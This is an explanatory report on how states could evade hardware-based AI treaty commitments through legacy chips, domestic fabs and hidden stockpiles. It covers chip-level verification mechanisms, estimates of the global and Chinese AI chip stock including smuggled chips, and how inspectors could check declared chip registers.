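# Legacy chips, domestic chip factories and stockpiles as ways around hardware-based AI commitments

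## What hardware-based AI commitments are and how a state could avoid them

A hardware-based AI commitment is a state's promise to limit how it develops or uses artificial intelligence, backed by controls on AI chips. AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Developers create a model by training it, which means adjusting it against large amounts of data. Training the most capable models takes thousands of AI chips running for months. A state might promise to train no model above a certain size, and let other states verify through the hardware in its data centers that it has kept the promise.

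No such agreement exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the international proposals as concepts or in early negotiation. The United States and China are the most important parties. Either could gain by cheating, and neither is likely to comply unless it can verify that the other is complying.

### Why computing power is the handle

Ansari gives three reasons for regulating computing power instead of data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny people advanced chips through export controls and licenses. The number of operations in a training run can be measured, and it roughly indicates what the resulting model can do.

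The supply chain also depends on a few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in leading AI chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

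*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in a data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Other states can therefore count a country's chips to estimate what computation it could run, but they need other evidence to learn how it is using them.

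### How to measure a training run

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

Speed is the chip's peak rate in FLOP per second, utilization is the fraction of that peak the chips reach, and time is the length of the run in seconds. A state with few chips outside an agreement can reach the same total as a state with more by running them for longer, provided nobody finds them before the run ends.

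Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure mixed fleets in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak arithmetic speed. This measure ignores memory and the links between chips, so two fleets with the same H100e may not be equally good at training AI models.

A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement forbids or monitors an activity. It can apply to total FLOP, which limits the training run, or to FLOP per second, which limits the cluster of chips. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold on total FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on the developer. The law relies on developers' own figures. Thresholds in draft international agreements differ widely.

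A state can also get around thresholds on training without hidden hardware. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four methods: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring capability from a larger model, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more computing power when running the model.

### What a hardware-enabled mechanism does

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function of a chip or its server that reports on, limits or licenses the chip's use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of the iPhone, which uses such a mechanism to stop unauthorized applications from running. The proposals for AI chips cover four main functions.

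One hardware mechanism reports a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. This is usually precise enough to tell which country the chip is in. Ansari considers the software version of this mechanism achievable in the near term.

Chips could also log their work. The H100 already contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory access and traffic between chips, but its makers designed them for debugging, and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) can access them. Keeping an accurate log would be much harder if the chip's owner had a motive to falsify it.

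A mechanism can also require a license. In the version CNAS describes, the chip uses up its license as it performs operations. Once the chip has done the authorized amount of work, it slows down or turns off until the owner obtains a new license.

The last function is to cap connections between chips. A chip might communicate at high speed only with a fixed group of others, which would prevent its owner from joining thousands of chips into one training cluster. Ansari considers chip-level caps speculative and questions how long they would remain useful, because developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

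Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection and export controls are available now, but the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most still require research and development. These are on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and hardware off-switches.

### A design meant for treaties

Most of these mechanisms require a state to trust whoever makes the chip or issues the license, which a rival has little reason to do. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design to take the place of the trusted third party that rival states lack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British government research agency ARIA, developed the design further.

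The design adds two parts to an AI chip. A guarantee processor, with an open-source design that any government could audit, sits between the chip and the outside world and has access to all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both the chip and the guarantee processor. An attempt to open it triggers a circuit that wipes the secret keys the device uses to sign its statements. The same circuit can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

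To check a training limit, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its intermediate results, stating how much computation went into them. The next device adds its own work and passes on the new total. The devices can then certify that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or the model's design. Receipts can also show that a data center did no secret training, because if the receipts for all its work add up to its full capacity, no capacity was left for a secret run. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting.

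FlexHEG devices could serve only for verification, or they could also enforce rules by blocking any operation that would take a training run over the agreed limit. In a multilateral version, several governments would have to cryptographically sign any rule change. A device that missed a scheduled update, due perhaps every three months, would stop working.

None of this is ready for use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect the main difficulties to be building a secure processor that others can verify and making the enclosure tamper-proof.

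### What "self-enforcing" means

A hardware commitment is self-enforcing when the chip itself blocks the forbidden computation. Ordinary arms control relies on states detecting violations and punishing them, whereas a rule built into the chip acts before a violation occurs. The rule would apply to smuggled chips as well as declared ones, and a government that changed its mind could not lift it on its own.

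All of this holds only for covered chips, meaning those under a working mechanism or monitoring regime. An uncovered chip has no guarantee processor to block anything. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the companion report on governance, that when only some chips are covered, enforcement adds to verification only against an actor willing to break the rules openly. Such an actor would move its work to chips without the mechanism, and making the mechanism harder to defeat would not prevent that move.

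### Three ways to have uncovered chips

The first supply is legacy chips, which were made before the agreed mechanism went into new ones. Data centers already use a large stock of them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that nobody can add integrated hardware to a chip after manufacture, though some controls could be retrofitted. They roughly estimate that manufacturers would take 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, and that the older generation would remain useful for frontier development for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work.

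The estimate may be too optimistic under an agreement. It assumes that the world's stock of AI computing keeps growing at its recent pace, so that old chips become a small share of the total. A treaty that capped chip production would slow that growth and keep legacy chips important for longer. A state with enough old chips could also still cross a fixed compute threshold, even after falling behind the frontier.

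A state with its own fabs (chip factories) can also make AI chips without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie observe that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for leading chips. But by the formula above, a larger number of slower chips can supply the same total, so a state does not need to match the best foreign chips to avoid its commitments.

A state could also hoard chips or their components before it signs. It might buy finished chips and leave them off its declaration, or store dies (the pieces of processed silicon at the heart of a chip) and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes beside them. Inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss these components, and a monitor who arrived at the fab after signing would not have seen the dies being made. Hoarded chips are usually legacy chips too, but other states don't know about them and so can't ask to monitor them,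 as they could with a commercial cloud company's legacy chips.

The two main parties, the United States and China, would have different concerns. Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask first about American legacy chips, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google run massive data centers. American negotiators would ask about Huawei's production and smuggled Nvidia chips. An agreement to put mechanisms in future chips would not by itself resolve either side's concerns.

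### Covert evasion and open withdrawal

A state can use chips that its commitments don't cover while pretending to comply, or it can announce that it is leaving. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has faced both. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), the agency found undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s. In the 1990s, it found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, which led to the country's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

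Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert and overt adversaries. A covert adversary cheats only where it expects to escape detection. It might put hundreds of specialists on the task, but random inspections and foreign intelligence limit what they can do. It also needs excuses for its actions. Aarne and Petrie note that if some chips routinely go missing, a government can divert others to a secret data center and report them as lost. An overt adversary doesn't need excuses and could assign thousands of experts to defeat the mechanisms across its whole fleet.

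A covert evader can safely use only chips that other states do not know about or cannot monitor, while a state that withdraws openly can use every uncovered chip on its territory, including legacy chips that it declared honestly. The danger of open withdrawal is measured by breakout time, which is how long the state would need, after deciding to break the agreement, to reach the capability the agreement forbids.

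Rules enforced in hardware are meant to lengthen breakout time. Aarne and Petrie argue that a state could not abandon such an agreement overnight, because its existing chips would still be bound by the old rules. It could leave only gradually, by producing new chips without the mechanism, which would give others time to react. This delay depends on the state having few uncovered chips when it leaves. A state with a large stock of legacy chips could start a forbidden training run at once.

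### The jobs an enforcement regime has to do

Nuclear safeguards distinguish completeness from correctness, and the distinction applies equally to chips. Completeness means that a state has declared every chip, and correctness means that it uses the declared chips as stated. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapted an IAEA framework along these lines, with separate checks for declared and undeclared computing. They reason that a cheating state will choose the check it is most likely to evade, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check. It may be weaker still, since small violations in several places can add up. Mechanisms on chips mostly help verify correctness, which achieves little if a state has left a large cluster undeclared.

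Koopmanschap and Barten turn this into three jobs. Their principle is that any capacity large enough to violate the agreement must be under control.

| Job | It succeeds when | Chips that make it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Keep known chips compliant | No monitored site violates the agreement | Declared legacy chips with no mechanism |
| Capture new chips | All new chips that could contribute to a violation enter monitored sites | Domestic production; chips assembled from hoarded parts |
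| Find hidden chips | No site above the threshold remains unknown | Hoarded chips; undeclared legacy chips |

If a regime accounts for every new chip, it needs to search only for hidden chips that existed when the agreement began, and their number can't grow. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they examined focus mostly on keeping known chips compliant. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as violations require less computing, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

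They are more optimistic about known chips, partly because inspectors can cut the power to a site as a last resort. They are confident that this job stays manageable at lower thresholds, but only when legacy and general-purpose chips without built-in security are excluded. They leave open whether external monitoring could cover every such chip. Under an agreement signed in the next few years, most of the chips to be controlled would be legacy chips. They also do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

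## Counting the AI chips that already exist

Mechanisms built into new chips would not cover existing chips, so the parties to an agreement would need to know how many chips exist and who has them. Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, and are based mainly on what companies tell their investors.

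### From revenue to chips

In Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, the calculation for Nvidia starts from the company's revenue:

number of chips of one model = hardware revenue × that model's share of revenue ÷ its average price

Revenue is the most reliable of the three inputs, because Nvidia reports it every quarter. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its AI computing products brought in $102.3 billion. A little of that came from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99% of the total as hardware revenue.

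The split among chip models is less certain. Nvidia describes it only in remarks to investors, such as a statement that its Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of one quarter's computing revenue. Epoch AI fills the gaps with its own estimates and assumes zero sales of the L40, a minor data center chip.

Prices are even harder to determine. Press and analyst estimates for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some cover the chip alone and others include a share of the server around it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's own split assigns about $126 billion to those chips. Dividing that by $25,000 gives 5 million chips, while dividing by $30,000 gives 4.2 million.

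Huang's figures, which run to October 2025, also provide a check on Epoch AI's finished model. The model's Hopper total is 4.3 million chips, compared with Huang's 4 million. Its Blackwell total is 2.54 million, about 15% below the 3 million derived from Huang's figure.

Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so there are few outside sales to count. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's chips, called TPUs, from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. Roughly $13 billion of that came from custom processors, and Google paid around $12 billion of it. Nobody publishes the price per TPU, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding Broadcom's likely profit margin to the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging. This gives about $12,000 for the newest TPU. Other analysts have put it at $8,000 to $13,000, and at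 $8,000 the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

The largest known error concerns Amazon. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, based on satellite images of two large data centers, company statements and guesses about how much of the fleet those sites held. In January 2026, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that Amazon had more than 2 million. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

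Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database span a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate, and the Trainium2 error was larger than that. The database leaves out gaming chips, chips from several smaller designers and Nvidia chips sold before 2022, which makes its total too low as a count of existing chips. But it also includes chips that have since failed or been retired, which pushes the total up.

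### The size of the stock

Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because a buyer may need weeks or months to install a delivery. If the usual delay is three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it is six months, about 12 million.

The 20 million figure is measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), not individual chips. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, so Google's newest TPU counts as 2.3 H100e. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls on China, counts as about 0.15. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which total only 224,000 H100e, but an inspector would still have to find and count all 1.5 million chips.

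Because H100e ignores memory, it can also understate a chip's usefulness. The H20 has unusually fast memory and may run a trained model better than an H100. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times. An agreement that counted only H100e would miss part of that growth.

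The stock is already much larger than it was at the end of 2025. It tripled during 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100e that year. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, buyers would add about 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total above 50 million by the end of the year. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e in the third quarter.

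### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the stock, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that the five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about 1 million H100e, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

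Epoch AI also has to estimate how Nvidia's sales divide among buyers, as its *Methodology* for ownership explains. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but it doesn't give their individual shares. Epoch AI takes those from financial analysts, who put Microsoft at about 21%, and compares them with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11%, but at that share in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also assumes that the largest buyers get a discount of 5 to 10%, which means they get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than at the average price.

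Some buyers disclose enough for a more direct count. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported having 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. The chips it added that year used 1,472 watts each, including their share of the servers' power. For 2025, CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimated that it had about 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100e. A fleet of that size should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

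Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power still has no named owner. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world total, so this comes to about 3 million H100e, around three times what Chinese companies own through official channels. Epoch AI's *FAQ* page lists the likely owners as dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own hardware, and research laboratories. Most smuggled chips appear to pass through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, so some of the chips with no named owner may be in China. The ownership figures also omit Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

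Even a complete list of owners would not show where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, almost all of them rented. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run would therefore need the cloud companies' customer records as well as their chip inventories. Epoch AI used customs records to work out where chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

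### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many reached China anyway in 2024 and 2025. A smuggled chip must leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a reseller, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from each of these stages.

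The diversion estimate starts from alleged cases in indictments and investigative journalism, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of the total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that passed servers on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips amount to about 111,000 H100e.

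Epoch AI adjusts this total down for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then up for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that 25% of diversion has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80% (a footnote gives 10 to 60%). Nobody has measured this rate for AI chips, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The assumed rate affects the estimate more than any single case does, because the same detected quantity implies eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%.

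The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had also banned the H20 and, according to the *Financial Times*, smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scaled up the result to include the rest.

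Both estimates use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives each estimate's range.

| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

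The combined estimate averages the two, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range, so the combined estimate looks more certain than either of the two. Its median equals about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the top of the range, China would have smuggled in more computing power than it bought legally and made at home combined.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure to reach its own estimate of 452,000 H100e over two years, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the same work. One discovery can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public.

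Estimates can also appear to conflict because they use different units. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which is close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e is higher because many of the chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips at the same prices as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e would have passed through Malaysia alone. That estimate fits all three ranges in the table, so it does little to narrow them.

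### China's total, from supply and from demand

ChinaTalk's two-part analysis *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds smuggled chips to the other sources of computing power available to Chinese companies.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
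| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The largest and least certain entry is for chips that Chinese companies use over the internet but that are located in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia. US export controls generally allowed this remote use as of early 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, likewise estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's computing power. Even an honest declaration by China of every chip on its soil would leave out the remote ones, so an agreement would need either the host countries as members or access to the cloud companies' records.

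The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips China would need for the AI work it appears to do. Running models for uses such as chatbots, recommendation systems and surveillance takes an estimated 237,000 H100e working continuously. Chips used this way are often idle or waiting, so ChinaTalk divides this figure by an assumed utilization of 55% and gets 431,000. For training, it estimates that Chinese developers use 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months of the year at 80% utilization supplies 2,336 hours, which implies another 128,000 H100e.

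Together these make about 558,000 H100e, far below the supply estimate. ChinaTalk closes the gap with a second utilization rate, the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment. It assumes 20%:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The answer would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. ChinaTalk chose 20% based on conversations and commonly proposed ranges. The two parts' writers did not share their results until both had finished, but the percentage is so uncertain that some choice of it could have matched almost any supply estimate.

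The calculation may also count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or sitting between training runs, and the 20% rate accounts for the same idle time again. When the training hours are spread over the whole year, only about 270,000 H100e are working at an average moment. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e.

Demand estimates are therefore too rough to expose a hidden stockpile of a few hundred thousand H100e, which would fall within the uncertainty about utilization. Chinese negotiators would have a similar problem counting American chips, even though American companies disclose more. Epoch AI's estimate for Trainium2 was off by 1.1 million chips, or roughly 730,000 H100e, which is more than its median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China.

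### How quickly covered chips would outnumber legacy chips

If every new chip in the world carries a mechanism from a certain date, and the total stock doubles every year, legacy chips make up 1/2^*t* of the total after *t* years. The table starts from the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 and ignores chips that fail or are scrapped. The last column shows the legacy share if an agreement instead held production at its 2025 level of about 13 million H100e a year.

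| Years after the start | Legacy stock (H100e) | Total stock if it doubles yearly (H100e) | Legacy share if stock doubles | Legacy share if production is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 20 million | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 20 million | 40 million | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 20 million | 80 million | 25% | 43% |
| 3 | 20 million | 160 million | 13% | 34% |
| 4 | 20 million | 320 million | 6% | 28% |

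In the doubling case, the legacy share halves each year because the total stock doubles, but the legacy stock stays at 20 million H100e. Those chips could do as much forbidden training in the fourth year as on the first day.

If the stock doubles yearly, each year before manufacturers adopt the mechanism also doubles the number of legacy chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs, and in that time a stock of 20 million H100e would grow to between 40 million and 320 million. At the growth rate of 2025, when the stock tripled, the legacy share would fall by two-thirds each year once the mechanism was in place, but each year of delay would triple the number of chips without it.

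If the mechanism had begun at the end of 2025, five American companies would have owned legacy chips totaling an estimated 14 million H100e or more. Chinese companies would have had about 1 million H100e from official sources, plus between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of smuggled chips. The United States would have far more hardware to bring under monitoring, while China would have to convince others that it had declared the smuggled chips too.

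## Declaring chip inventories and checking the declarations

Outside estimates of a country's AI chips can be wrong by hundreds of thousands, so an agreement would need each state to declare its own chips and let others check the list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for this in a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, though they describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body under their joint control would keep the records.

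### Which chips count

No clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft bases its limit on cluster size. A state must declare any cluster with more than 16 H100e of computing power or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). The memory limit would cover some clusters of H20s that the computing limit would miss. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links join them, or if they work together on one task. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit.

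Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 by calculating how much training an undeclared cluster could do. At 50% utilization with 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Their owner could therefore do some training that requires approval under the draft, but would struggle to do any that it bans. The limit would affect few individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They expect clusters this small to be hard to find, but think the limit may still have to fall to 8.

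The draft forbids owners of smaller groups of chips from linking them or rotating them among sites to avoid monitoring. An inventory would not reveal whether anyone was doing so. The ban on linking matters because 63 groups of 16 H100s training one model together would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days if slow connections did not reduce their speed. Real connections would make the training take longer.

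### The register and the declared sites

Each state would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find its clusters, gather them into declared sites and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips in each cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would have to update it at least every 90 days.

Nuclear plants give the IAEA itemized lists of their nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar report for data centers, covering memory, networking and cooling equipment as well as chips. Krawec suggests keeping these reports confidential, as states' nuclear declarations are, because companies might then be more willing to take part. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power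 to demand such reports.

Under the draft agreement, large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but they would be monitored. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips to larger sites, though they could keep using them remotely. With fewer sites, inspections would require fewer people, and other states could more easily disable the chips if the host state broke the agreement. But moving the chips would also put them in buildings with the power and networking for large training runs, which would help a state that later withdrew openly.

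In an appendix, Scher and colleagues give a faster schedule for the largest clusters. Monitoring would begin on the first day for those above 10,000 H100e, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years, although the treaty text requires states to consolidate all of them within 120 days. Even under the faster schedule, a cluster of 5,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, well before its deadline on day 10.

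### Comparing the register with other records

To check a register, inspectors need records that the declaring state did not write. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers, such as Dell and Supermicro. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds factory output logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase data from large cloud companies. Inspectors could then calculate a balance:

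chips made or imported − chips exported − chips destroyed − chips declared = chips unaccounted for

Suppose that 1,040,000 chips entered a country, which later exported 30,000 and destroyed 10,000. If it declares 990,000, then 10,000 are missing.

Inspectors can also trace a random sample of chips through purchase orders, invoices, export filings, bills of lading and warehouse receipts, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They rate this method's effectiveness as low when used alone, because a determined smuggler can forge documents. Chips also get harder to trace with each sale. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, and the distributors usually sell to a large network of small resellers. US export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are at its site today.

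Chinese inspectors checking Google's TPUs would need records from Google's suppliers, Broadcom and TSMC. American inspectors checking Huawei's chips would depend on records held by Chinese companies unless they could also monitor the factories. Smuggled chips, like the 50,000 missing from Megaspeed's sites, would appear as a shortfall in the records of the country that first imported them, not in China's. An agreement would therefore need the cooperation of countries along the smuggling routes.

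### How many chips to inspect

A state could make the balance come out right by listing chips that it has secretly moved elsewhere. To catch this, inspectors can pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *p* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them, then

probability of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors must check a random sample of at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) declared chips, where *p* is the fraction missing. If 1% are missing, they must check 299.

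The table applies this to a register of 1 million H100s and assumes inspectors would not check the same chip twice. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about training speed.

| Chips missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 299 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | About 29,500 | 117 days |
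| 16 | About 171,000 | 2 years |

Sampling works well against large diversions, but inspectors could not realistically use it to enforce a 16-chip limit. As *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, inspectors also need more samples as chips and algorithms improve, because fewer chips can then train an equally capable model.

Inspectors could spread the work over time. If 1% of the declared chips, or 10,000, were missing and inspectors checked 100 chips each quarter, they would have a 63% chance of finding a missing chip in the first quarter and a 95% chance within three quarters. But the missing chips could finish a forbidden training run in just over a day, so inspectors would probably discover the violation only after the model existed.

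The same reasoning applies to sites. If a state declares 200 sites and 10 of them have fewer chips than it claims, inspectors must visit 51 to have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If only one site has fewer chips than claimed, they must visit 190 for the same chance of reaching it.

### Fake chips and honest inspections

These figures assume that an inspector who asks to see a missing chip will always notice that it is missing. In the Supermicro smuggling case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants filled warehouses with replica servers that did not work. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and an accomplice using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas (Fortune, 2026). *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) says this happened shortly before a US Commerce Department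 inspection in December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

If replicas fooled inspectors half the time, the inspectors would need to check 598 chips instead of 299 to catch a 1% diversion. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then turning on the chip and having it prove its identity with the secret key stored inside it. This would expose a replica that was only an empty box with a serial number sticker, but it might not expose a government's more sophisticated fake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the most capable states could probably break the security of existing chips. A state that extracted a chip's key could make another device answer in its place.

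Inspectors could also ask the owner to send them the chip. Avellar and Grunewald designed a version of this for US export controls that would give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country. But a state hiding chips within its own borders could retrieve one in time, so the method would be weaker for checking a national declaration.

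A state might also show the same chips at two sites. In 1992, IAEA inspectors in South Africa checked uranium inventories at different sites at nearly the same time to guard against double counting. For chips, inspectors could block transfers at several sites while they compared serial numbers.

### Keeping track of transfers

Once inspectors have accepted a register, they need to track every change to it. Under the draft, a state must give at least 14 days' notice before it moves any AI chips, even within its own territory. The technical body must approve the move and can demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage. Inspectors may watch the move. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving states must agree on the route and confirm receipt. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

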